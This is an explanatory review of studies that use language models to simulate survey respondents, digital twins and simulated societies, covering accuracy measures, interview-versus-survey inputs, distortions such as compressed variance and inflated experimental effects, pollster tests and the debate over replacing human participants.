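The original 2024 simulations used GPT-4o and took more steps than the Opus 5.5 ones. The model first took notes on each transcript in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each survey question, the software picked the most suitable expert and added that expert's notes to the transcript. The model then described who might choose each option, considered why this participant might choose it, weighed the options and answered. Park and colleagues dropped the notes for Opus 5.5 because they made no difference.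 In a test on 64 participants, neither the longer reasoning prompt nor more reasoning effort changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

To find out how much the interview adds, the team built five simulations of every participant, each with different information:

- five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party)
- a paragraph the participant had written about themselves
- the participant's other survey answers
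- the interview
- the interview and the survey answers together

### Where the "85%" comes from

Park and colleagues posted the first version in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In its best-known result, simulations based on interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. People repeated about 80% of their answers, so the simulations matched about 68% of answers, not 85%.

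*Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) correctly quotes the 85% figure while introducing 3,200 simulated Canadians who rate their government's AI strategy. But those simulations use survey profiles rather than interviews, so we can't infer their accuracy from that figure.

The 85% is a normalised accuracy, which the team had chosen in advance as a measure:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / person's test-retest consistency

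Dividing by consistency is reasonable, because nobody should expect a simulation to predict answers that people change at random. But the resulting score can exceed 1.0. Suppose someone is torn over a question and answers yes 80% of the time. They will repeat their earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a simulation that always answers yes will match their answer 80% of the time.

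With corrected code and a shorter list of questions, the GPT-4o interview simulations now score 65.6%, or 0.83 after normalising. Park and colleagues say that their corrections did not materially change the results. That is fair for accuracy, but the correlation between the simulations' survey answers and people's own fell a good deal, from 0.74 to 0.61. The correlation for the retest fell from 0.87 to 0.80. Both fell when a script was fixed that had compared answers with the wrong question's options from the 27th question on.

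### How much of the gap the simulations close

Normalised accuracy divides a simulation's accuracy by 79.5%, the rate at which participants matched their own answers on a retest. The scale starts at zero, but always predicting the sample's most common answer is right 59.3% of the time and scores 0.75. The combined simulation is right 72.8% of the time and scores 0.92, which is less impressive against a baseline of 0.75 than against zero.

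A more informative measure is how far a simulation gets from the commonest answer towards the person's own consistency:

gap closed = (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

For the combined simulation, this is 13.5 / 20.2, or 67%. The table gives the same calculation for both models. (The normalised figures are averages of each person's own ratio, so some are slightly higher than dividing the two averages would give.)

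| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o accuracy | Gap closed | Opus 5.5 accuracy | Normalised | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | −15% | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Self-written paragraph | 56.2% | −15% | 59.7% | 0.76 | 2% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 28% | 69.3% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 31% | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 45% | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

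On a 150-question survey, choosing the most common answer to each question would match about 89 of a person's answers. The interview simulation would match about 104, and the combined simulation about 109. The person, retaking the survey two weeks later, would match about 119 of their own original answers.

The newer model made a bigger difference than the normalised figures suggest. For interviews, the normalised figure rose only from 0.83 to 0.88, but the share of the gap closed rose from 31% to 50%. With GPT-4o, predictions based on demographics were worse than predictions that ignored who the person was. The improvement isn't specific to Anthropic's model. In a test on 50 participants, using the original reasoning prompt but not the expert notes, GPT-6.1 Sol was five points more accurate than GPT-4o and tied with Opus 5.5.

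Predicting the most common answer to each question is a somewhat unfair baseline, because someone has to run a survey to find that answer. This hardly matters for questions that the General Social Survey asks regularly. On 132 such questions, the most common answers from the public 2022 survey were right 56.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the sample's own most common answers. For a new question, a simulation based on demographics may predict responses about as well as the most common answer would, without requiring a survey.

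Park and colleagues also compared the simulations with a stronger baseline, decision trees that predicted each answer from a person's demographics and other survey answers. Trees trained on about 840 other participants' answers to the same question were right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the combined simulation, which was given nobody's answers to the question. Trees trained on only 200 people's answers were right 69.8% of the time, slightly more often than the interview simulation. A researcher who has already asked a few hundred people a question may therefore gain little accuracy from a language model, so the simulation is more useful for new questions.

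### Did the interview give away the answers?

Some interview questions were almost the same as survey questions. For example, both the interview and the survey asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. A model can answer such a survey question by copying from the transcript, without predicting anything.

Park and colleagues therefore had a language model compare all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions, and then reviewed the flagged and uncertain pairs themselves. A person they hired to check 500 pairs found one more overlap. They removed 27 survey questions, and the current figures are based on the remaining 150. One of the removed questions asked for the participant's astrological sign, which the model could work out because the interviewer had asked for a date of birth. With all 177 questions, the interview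 simulation would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%. The removal probably also explains most of the fall from 0.85 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

The survey simulations have a similar problem, and the team dealt with it less strictly. The software removes the question being tested from the prompt but leaves closely related ones. When the question is about sex before marriage, for example, the prompt still contains the participant's opinion of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. In a GPT-4o test on 100 participants, removing the whole block of related questions lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 60.2%. Simulations based on interviews scored 64.0% for the same people. If Opus 5.5 behaves similarly, surveys match interviews only when the survey has already covered the topic.

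The survey simulations have another small advantage because they predict a person's answers from others given on the same occasion, and a mood that affects one answer may affect the rest. When tested against the answers people gave two weeks later, the interview simulations score 68.5% and the survey simulations 67.7%.

Another study supports using survey answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) gave a model roughly 175 answers from each person in a group of older Europeans. Its predictions of their attitudes to retirement were closer to their real answers than predictions based on demographics.

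### Answers stated, implied and guessed

A long interview reveals many survey answers even when its questions don't match the survey's. Opus 5.5 checked 200 participants' interviews for answers to each of the 150 survey questions. On average, it classified 10.5% of the answers as stated in the interview and another 31% as implied.

Some implied answers are nearly certain. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, so they almost certainly had no supervisor at work. Another said they didn't trust banks lately and preferred credit unions, which more or less answers a question about confidence in banks. Other inferences are less certain, such as guessing someone's view of the death penalty from their description of themselves as very liberal.

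For the remaining questions, about 59%, the model found neither a statement nor a clear hint, yet the interview simulation was about five points more accurate than one based on demographics alone. Park and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps many hints that are too weak to support an answer alone add up over a two-hour interview. The labels may also have missed some real hints, since the same model both judged the transcripts and answered the survey.

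Interviews are better for facts than for opinions. They contained or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and voting. So the interview simulation scored 4.4 points higher than the survey simulation on facts and behaviour, while the survey simulation did better on confidence in institutions and on gender, sexuality and family. This is probably why combining the two scores about three points higher than using either alone.

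### Shorter interviews and summaries

Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. Opus 5.5 could then answer 244 questions as one of them for about 72 cents. Collecting the interviews is therefore the expensive part, and shorter interviews would save money.

Removing a random 80% of each interview's questions and answers lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth kept 74% of the full interview's lead over demographics. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because a random fifth of a two-hour conversation still covers work, health, politics and religion, and participants may have said more in the second hour because they had become comfortable in the first. Finding out would require a study that ran short interviews.

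The participants' way of speaking mattered very little. The team had GPT-4o reduce each transcript to bullet points, which kept the facts and removed most of the phrasing. Simulations based on these summaries were right 68.7% of the time and kept 91% of the full transcript's lead.

Decision trees given each transcript as an embedding reduced to 128 numbers scored 61.6%, no better than trees given only demographics. What the person said evidently has to stay in a form from which the model can draw conclusions, such as that someone on disability has no supervisor.

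### Personality

The personality inventory scores each person from 1 to 5 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues measured how well the simulated scores correlated with the person's own across the five traits, and how far off they were on average.

| | Correlation (r) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Sample's average scores for everyone | – | 0.65 |
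| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Same person two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 |

To predict one trait, the survey simulation used the person's answers about the other four, along with their General Social Survey answers.

The correlations overstate the simulations' accuracy because they compare the five traits within one person, and many people probably have similar profiles, for instance rating themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. A simulation can score well by reproducing that typical profile. The simulation given only demographics has a correlation of 0.73, even though its average error is no smaller than if everyone were assigned the sample's average scores. A harder test is how well a simulation ranks people on each trait, such as extraversion or anxiety. The interview simulation's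 correlation on this test averaged 0.56 across the five traits, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

Richer information improves the simulations on either measure. The combined simulation has an error of 0.47, about halfway between 0.65 for the sample average and 0.30 for the retest.

### Who is harder to simulate

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Park and colleagues compared the groups whose survey answers the simulations predicted best and worst. The table shows the gap between them in percentage points.

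| Groups compared by | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Some groups change their own answers more than others, so the simulation's accuracy gaps between groups should be compared with the gaps in people's own consistency. By ideology, education and income, the combined simulation's accuracy gaps are no larger than the consistency gaps, and they are smaller than when the model is given only demographics. With only demographics, GPT-4o matched 62.9% of extremely liberal participants' answers but 48.9% of conservatives' answers.

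Interviews doubled the accuracy gap between racial groups, from 1.8 to 3.6 points. Accuracy still rose for every racial group, and the new gap is about the same as the one in people's own consistency. The gap may have been smaller without interviews because simulations based on little information about anyone are about equally inaccurate for everyone. Gaps by gender were under one point for every kind of simulation.

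The education figures need more caution than the others. Only about 24 of the 1,052 participants had no high school diploma, and their agents had the lowest accuracy of any group.

### Games that interviews did not help with

In the dictator game, a participant receives $5 and decides how much to give to another participant, who has no say. Two more decisions come from a trust game, in which one player can send money, which is tripled, and the other chooses how much to return. The other two games are a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. Park and colleagues scaled every choice from 0 to 1 and measured the average error.

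Richer information did not make the simulations more accurate. The error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with interviews, and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. In the dictator game, the simulations based on demographics were off by about 94 cents and those based on interviews by about 96 cents.

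Opus 5.5 examined 200 of the transcripts and found none in which the person said how they would play. It found a basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. Somebody can talk for two hours about family, faith and money without revealing whether they would give a stranger two dollars. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

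The games are also hard to predict because people are inconsistent in them. Among 200 participants, only 53% of choices were the same two weeks later, compared with 80% of survey answers. Within each game, the correlation between a person's two choices averaged 0.44. The correlation between the interview simulation's choices and the person's was 0.11, better than the 0.04 from demographics but too weak to identify the generous players. The simulated players also tended to send less in the trust game and contribute less to the shared pot than real people, which biases the results for the whole sample as well as for individuals.

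## How simulated samples differ from real ones

A simulation can be right about most people's answers, and about the average answer to every question, and still misrepresent the population. Imagine a town of 50 liberals and 50 conservatives who are considering a new tax and a new gun law. Among the liberals, 80% favour the tax and 80% favour the gun law. Among the conservatives, 20% favour each. Within either camp, a person's view of the tax gives no clue to their view of the gun law. A simulation that has only each resident's politics to go on does best by giving everyone their camp's usual answers:

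| | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Favour both | 34 | 50 |
| Favour only the tax | 16 | 0 |
| Favour only the gun law | 16 | 0 |
| Favour neither | 34 | 50 |

The simulation gets 80% of the answers right and matches the real town's 50% support for both the tax and the gun law. But 32 real residents support one measure and oppose the other, while no simulated resident does. The correlation between the two opinions is 0.36 in the real town and 1 in the simulated one. A campaigner using the simulation to look for people who support the tax but oppose the gun law would wrongly conclude that there are none.

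### Eight distortions

A distortion is a systematic difference between the statistics of a simulated sample and those of the real one. In simulations of 1,052 Americans, Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier critics had reported. They compared the results when Claude Opus 5.5 was given five demographic facts about each person with the results when it was given the person's interview and survey answers.

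| Distortion | What the number measures | Demographics | Interview and surveys | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Distance between simulated and real averages, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variance | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distorted distributions | Wasserstein distance, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
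| Over-correlated answers | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of all variation that lies along a single scale | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated effects | Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
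| Over-rational play | Lean towards the most profitable choice in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The last column comes from this formula:

gap closed = (demographic value − combined value) / (demographic value − people's value)

Its median is 53.5%, halfway between 50% and 57%. Interviews alone closed a median of 42% and surveys alone 40%.

The invented town has three of these distortions in an extreme form. The simulated residents' two opinions are too strongly correlated, each opinion follows ideology too closely, and a single left-right scale accounts for all the variation among them, compared with 68% among real residents. The average and spread of answers to each question match the real ones exactly, so a researcher who checked one question at a time would find nothing wrong.

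Five demographic facts produce this pattern because every answer depends on them, so the answers rise and fall together. An interview adds details, such as a bad experience with a bank, that affect one answer but not the others. This is probably why it widens the spread of answers and weakens the correlations between them, though Park and colleagues say they don't fully understand the improvement.

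Adding interviews and surveys moved the simulations away from default answers. When the model simulated 200 participants with no personal information, it gave all 200 the same answer on 83% of questions. Simulations based on demographics agreed with this generic respondent 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys added, agreement with the generic respondent fell to 64% and agreement with the actual person rose to 73%.

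About half of each gap remained, except in the games, and none of the confidence intervals reached the human value. People changing their minds doesn't fully explain the remaining error, since participants' own averages shifted by only 0.03 standard deviations in two weeks, compared with 0.16 for the simulations. One likely cause is that the model still lacks information about many answers and defaults to typical ones. The size of the problem also depends on the model. GPT-4o showed little compression of variance even when given only demographics.

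### Are the simulated players really too rational?

Richer information made no difference to over-rational play in the economic games. To measure over-rational play, Park and colleagues worked out which choice would have earned a participant the most against the other participants. In most of the games, that choice is to give, return or contribute nothing. In the trust game it is to send everything, because the second player returned 47% of the tripled money on average and the sender needs only a third back to break even. The score is how much closer the simulated average is to the most profitable choice than the real average is, averaged over the five games. Errors in the other direction count as zero.

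Nearly all of the combined simulation's average difference of 0.043 from real participants comes from one of the five games. Real participants put 74% of their money into the shared pot, while simulated ones put in 56%. That difference of 0.18 adds 0.036 to the five-game average. The generic respondent, which had no personal information, put in exactly half. A calculating player would contribute nothing, so "over-rational" may be the wrong description. A model that chooses the middle when it lacks information would get a similar score, and the interviews contained almost nothing about how anybody would play.

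The largest improvement also doesn't count toward the score. In the prisoner's dilemma, simulations based on demographics cooperated 98% of the time, compared with 64% for people. Using interviews and surveys lowered the simulated rate to between 68% and 75%. This didn't affect the score, which counts only errors toward the profitable choice, because cooperating too much is an error in the other direction. When Park and colleagues counted errors in both directions, the combined simulation closed 42% of the gap, almost all of it in the prisoner's dilemma.

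The evidence of excessive rationality is better for questions that have a correct answer. Garzón and colleagues found that agents based on demographics gave too many correct answers to questions about finance and arithmetic, and too few wrong answers and "don't knows". Adding each person's survey answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Even if a model is given an interview in which somebody says they left school at 16, it still has to predict which questions that person would get wrong.

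### Experiments with the right direction and the wrong size

Park and colleagues also ran the study's five published experiments on the simulations. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d.

| What the experiment varied or tested | People | Demographics | Interview and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent and judgements of harm | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Fairness and emotional reactions | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.71 |
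| Benefits of stepping into a conflict | 0.90 | 7.38 | 5.18 |
| Dehumanisation and willingness to harm | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.62 |

The figure of 32.37 arises because nearly all the simulated people within each condition behaved the same way. With demographics alone, all 513 simulated people in one condition chose a particular option, and only one of the 539 in the other condition chose it.

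A small spread inflates d because d is the difference between conditions divided by the spread. In the combined simulation, the small spread accounts for about 37% of the inflation, measured on a logarithmic scale across the four experiments that showed a clear effect in people. The rest comes from differences between conditions that are too large. A researcher who used the combined simulation to plan the trust experiment would recruit eight people per group, but detecting the real effect requires 145.

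The combined simulation exaggerated the effect of perceived intent about twofold and that of fairness more than sevenfold, so dividing every simulated effect by five wouldn't correct the exaggeration. Simulations based on demographics also produced a false positive in the dehumanisation experiment, where people showed no significant effect.

The combined simulation predicted the ranking of the effects much better than their sizes. Its effects correlated 0.92 with people's, but with only five experiments, the confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) provides far more evidence. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 simulated American participants in 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was just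 as high for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the results.

Simulated predictions can correlate well with real results and still overstate the effects, because multiplying every prediction by eight leaves the correlation unchanged. A charity with 20 draft appeals could reasonably use such predictions to choose five to test on people, but it shouldn't use them to forecast how much money the best one will raise.

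### Digital twins in 19 new studies

Park and colleagues tested their simulations mostly on established questions, while Peng, Gui and colleagues tried new ones in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). A digital twin is a simulation built from one real person's data to answer as that person would. The team used an existing panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. The team invited them back for 19 preregistered studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The team also gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it respond to the same studies as that person.

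Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
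| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Basing digital twins on hundreds of a person's answers instead of demographics improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant, but it did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on the hundreds of answers might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

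On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the digital twins varied less from one another than the people they simulated did. The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about as accurate as the average from a random sample of ten people.

The twins also trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, yet they rated creative ideas lower because they came from humans. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly. Default options strongly affected their choices in a classic experiment but had no effect in a new one, which suggests that the model had learned about the classic experiment from its training text.

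GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek did no better overall than GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to 0, which reached a correlation of 0.232. These low correlations are partly due to the task, because the 500 answers apparently contain little that helps predict these outcomes. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29.

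Park and colleagues' better results are more likely due to how closely the personal information related to the questions than to the use of interviews instead of surveys. A person's answers about religion and politics help predict their other answers on those topics. When Park and colleagues moved to economic games, which the interviews hardly covered, the correlation across people fell to 0.11, lower than Peng's average. On the General Social Survey, survey answers without any interview were as useful as the interview.

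Both studies compare their simulations with people, but neither team is neutral about what to do next. Three members of Park's team have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. Peng and colleagues released their data so that others can try to build better twins.

### What pollsters found

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a test comparing synthetic surveys built from digital twins with high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A second chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), again finds stereotyping and compressed variance: the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly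 universal.

Overall accuracy depends on how often pollsters have asked the question before. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or more obscure questions. Raising the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a real random sample, that increase would cut the sampling error on an evenly split question from about 2.2 points to 0.7, so almost all of THESEUS's error must be bias that its agents share.

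Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a financial interest in this result, but the pattern is expected. A model can learn Trump's approval rating from thousands of published polls, but those polls also make a simulation unnecessary.

The two tests found opposite errors in the differences between groups. Pew found exaggerated differences, while THESEUS pulled every party's supporters towards an even split and was off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Researchers therefore can't correct a new simulation by assuming that it exaggerates group differences, and have to measure its errors against real answers from the same groups.

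Stereotyping would matter even if its errors cancelled out in the overall results. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. For some groups, when a model was told to answer as a member, its answers resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than members' own answers. The models' answers were also less varied than those of real members. Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to outsiders' imitations to the training text, where a label such as "blind" appears mostly in what others write about blind people, because people seldom state their own identity when they write. Simulated participants are therefore less suitable for studies that aim to hear from groups usually described by others.

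### Training on human answers

The simulations described so far all rely on prompts, but Park and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model with public weights, on data from the participants. Each training example contained one person's interview and survey answers, except for the answers to be predicted, which served as the target. They tested the model only on people whose data it had not been trained on.

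Training raised the model's accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2%, compared with 72.8% for Opus 5.5 with the same information. It also closed a median of 69.3% of the distortion gaps. The same training with only demographic facts produced 62.2% accuracy and closed 28% of the gaps, so the improvement depends on detailed information about each person as well as examples of how other people answered.

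In the experiments, the median ratio of the trained model's effects to people's was 1.0, but the model doubled one effect and predicted none in another experiment where people had shown a clear one. The version trained on demographics had a median ratio of 0, so it mostly erased the effects. Park and colleagues count this as closing 86% of the gap, because 0 is much closer than the baseline of 8.2 to people's value of 1. But a simulation that shows no effects would be no more useful to a planner than one that exaggerates them.

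Training also failed to make the model's choices in the games match people's. The trained model sent 90% of its money in the trust game and put 90% into the shared pot, while people sent 68% and put in 74%. Before training, it had given too little. The trained model also gave the same answer for nearly every simulated participant.

The main limitation is that training requires other people's answers to the same questions the researcher wants to ask. A model trained this way could fill in missing answers for part of a large panel, or extend a survey of 1,000 people to others who have given interviews. It can't predict answers to a question that nobody has been asked, and the main appeal of simulation is the prospect of doing so.

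Binz and colleagues (2025) described Centaur, an attempt at a more general model, in *Nature*. They trained a version of Meta's Llama on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama, and usually better than models that psychologists had designed for the task. It predicts each choice from the same person's earlier choices in the experiment, which are direct evidence of behaviour that interviews about family and politics don't provide.

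Centaur did worse than GPT when Peng and colleagues used it to run their digital twins. They suggest that the older Llama model it is built on, how they formatted the questions, or the unfamiliar tasks may explain the result. Centaur's success at predicting the next choice in a laboratory game did not carry over to simulating a particular person in a survey.

### Should simulations replace participants?

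In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) raise objections to replacing participants that more accurate simulation would not resolve. They argue that research with people should include those it affects, represent them and lead to an understanding of them. A participant can refuse a question, object to its premise or complain about the project. A company that simulates its disabled customers perfectly may learn what they would say without giving them any part in the research.

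In *Simulacrum of Stories*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2025) had 19 qualitative researchers interview a language model playing a participant, using questions from their own work. Many were surprised that the model told familiar stories. As the conversations went on, they found that its answers lacked context and the sense that a real person had lived through the events. They also worried about using a community's experiences without its consent. Their first impression is a reason for caution, since even experts may need several exchanges to notice what is missing from the answers.

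In a position paper, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulation is a promising research method and already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. They think researchers can make progress on five problems that limit wider use: a lack of diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling the user what they want to hear), alienness (reaching humanlike answers by a nonhuman process) and poor generalisation to new situations. One co-author, Michael Bernstein, also worked on Smallville and the study of 1,052 Americans.

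The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A researcher who tests a questionnaire on simulated people, fixes a confusing question and then surveys real people has excluded nobody. Park and colleagues write that their findings don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones. The conflict arises when researchers skip the human study because simulation is so cheap. Even a simulation used only as a pilot can mislead them. Researchers routinely use pilot studies to decide how many people to recruit, and the inflated effects would lead them to recruit groups of eight where they needed 145.

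Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast doesn't require talking to anyone, and an election forecast can be checked against the result. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin in 14 races by a typical 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. A poll on how people feel about their lives has no such result to check against. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that the Pew Research Center doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew has also called asking real people a core philosophical point of polling, even if AI gets better at imitating their answers.

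There is also a compromise. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose combining a real sample with a larger simulated one. The researcher simulates the people who were surveyed as well as many who weren't, and uses the errors on the first group to correct the second. If simulated answers are unlimited and correlate r with real ones, n real respondents become worth:

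effective sample size = n / (1 − r²)

If simulated and real answers correlate at 0.197, as Peng and colleagues found, adding simulated answers makes a survey of 1,000 people about as precise as a survey of 1,040. At 0.56, the average correlation for personality traits in Park and colleagues' interview simulations, it becomes about as precise as a survey of 1,460, but only if the researcher already has interviews with the additional people being simulated.

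## Does the character come from the architecture or from the prompt?

The 2026 simulations of 1,052 Americans omit nearly all the software that surrounded a Smallville resident, which raises the question of what that software contributed. The Stanford team's work on Smallville and the simulator account of language models suggest different answers.

### Two arguments

Put as premises and a conclusion, the engineering argument runs roughly like this:

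- A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next.
- A lasting character has to act consistently with a past that keeps growing.
- A prompt can't hold all of that past, or the model uses it badly when it does.
- So software outside the model has to store the past, select from it and draw conclusions, and this software is what builds a lasting character.

Park and colleagues accepted in 2023 that a model alone could simulate a person's behaviour at a single moment. They claimed that their architecture helped keep that behaviour coherent over days.

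The simulator argument starts from the model instead:

- A model trained to predict text continues it as the people in the text probably would.
- Whatever the software does for a character reaches the model only as text.
- Two very different programs that send the same prompt will therefore get the same range of replies.
- So the model produces the character, and the software only selects the text that conditions it.

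The premises don't contradict each other. Each argument also has one outdated part. Longer context windows have removed the shortage of space for any simulation as short as Smallville's. The claim that a model continues text as the people in it would was about base models, which few simulations now use.

### One formula for both

Both arguments describe the same step, in which the software samples a character's next action:

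action ~ p_M( · | persona, situation, R(m))

Here p_M is the probability distribution of the model M, m is everything in the character's memory, and R(m) is whatever the retrieval function returns from it. After each action, the memory grows:

new m = old m + what the character perceived and did + any reflections and plans

The simulator account emphasizes p_M and treats everything to the right of the bar as a single prompt. The engineering account emphasizes R and the growth of m. For a single action, the simulator account is right almost by definition, because R(m) is just text in the prompt. Over a week, though, Isabella's prompt depends on which sentences the software kept and which it retrieved, and p_M alone doesn't determine that.

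*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same formula for Concordia, Google DeepMind's library for building simulated societies. Concordia puts the architecture first. A researcher assembles an agent from components, each of which keeps a short English statement about one aspect of the character, such as identity, plans or money. A hunger component might count the calories the agent has eaten. The model updates most components from memory, then samples an action based on all of them.

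The design follows a theory by the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, in which people act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Vezhnevets and colleagues expect a language model to answer these questions reasonably well because its training data includes so much human culture. The architecture-first system therefore depends on the simulator account's main premise. Vezhnevets and colleagues also accept that some habits are not represented in the architecture. For example, an agent may avoid obscenity because of the network's weights, even if its memory contains no sentence about obscenity.

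Concordia has a component that the simulator account lacks, a separate program called the Game Master, named after the storyteller in *Dungeons & Dragons*. An agent's output is only an attempt, and the Game Master determines what actually happens. It also keeps track of quantities such as money and votes. If an agent with $5 tries to spend $8, the Game Master can reject the purchase and report the failure back to the agent. A model continuing a story has no such separate record, so a character who has run out of money can easily buy something later in the story. The agent in Concordia still receives its balance as text, but neither the model nor the character's description determines that balance.

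### Keep the memories and change the model

If a character consists of its stored memories, replacing the model should change it little. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) observes that many agent systems are built on this assumption and keep an agent's identity in files outside the model. It adds that earlier studies mostly measured drift within one model or tested whether a memory format survives a move, and did not isolate the effect of changing the model.

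The five towns of *Emergence World* come close to such a test. Pajiba, an entertainment site, lists a conflict mediator and a community anchor among the roles that all five shared. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that, despite having a mediator, the town run by Grok saw its agents commit 180 crimes before they died out, while the Claude town stayed peaceful. This is strong evidence that p_M matters, but it isn't a true swap, because each town accumulated its own history from the first hour and nobody moved the Claude town's memories into Grok partway through.

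The simulations of real people allow a cleaner comparison because Park and colleagues gave two models the same interviews and surveys. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by an average of 4.1 points across the five kinds of simulation. Replacing five demographic facts with the interview and survey answers raised it by about 12 points with either model, roughly three times as much. The prompts and settings changed along with the model, though tests on Opus 5.5 suggest that this mattered little. Despite its higher average accuracy on the survey, Opus 5.5 with interviews alone exaggerated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 5.2, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o.

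The two results are consistent if the model matters most for behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify. A two-hour interview contains enough information to answer many survey questions, but a job title such as "engineer" doesn't indicate whether somebody steals. This favours the simulator account, though it also means that developers can make a character more consistent across models by describing it in more detail.

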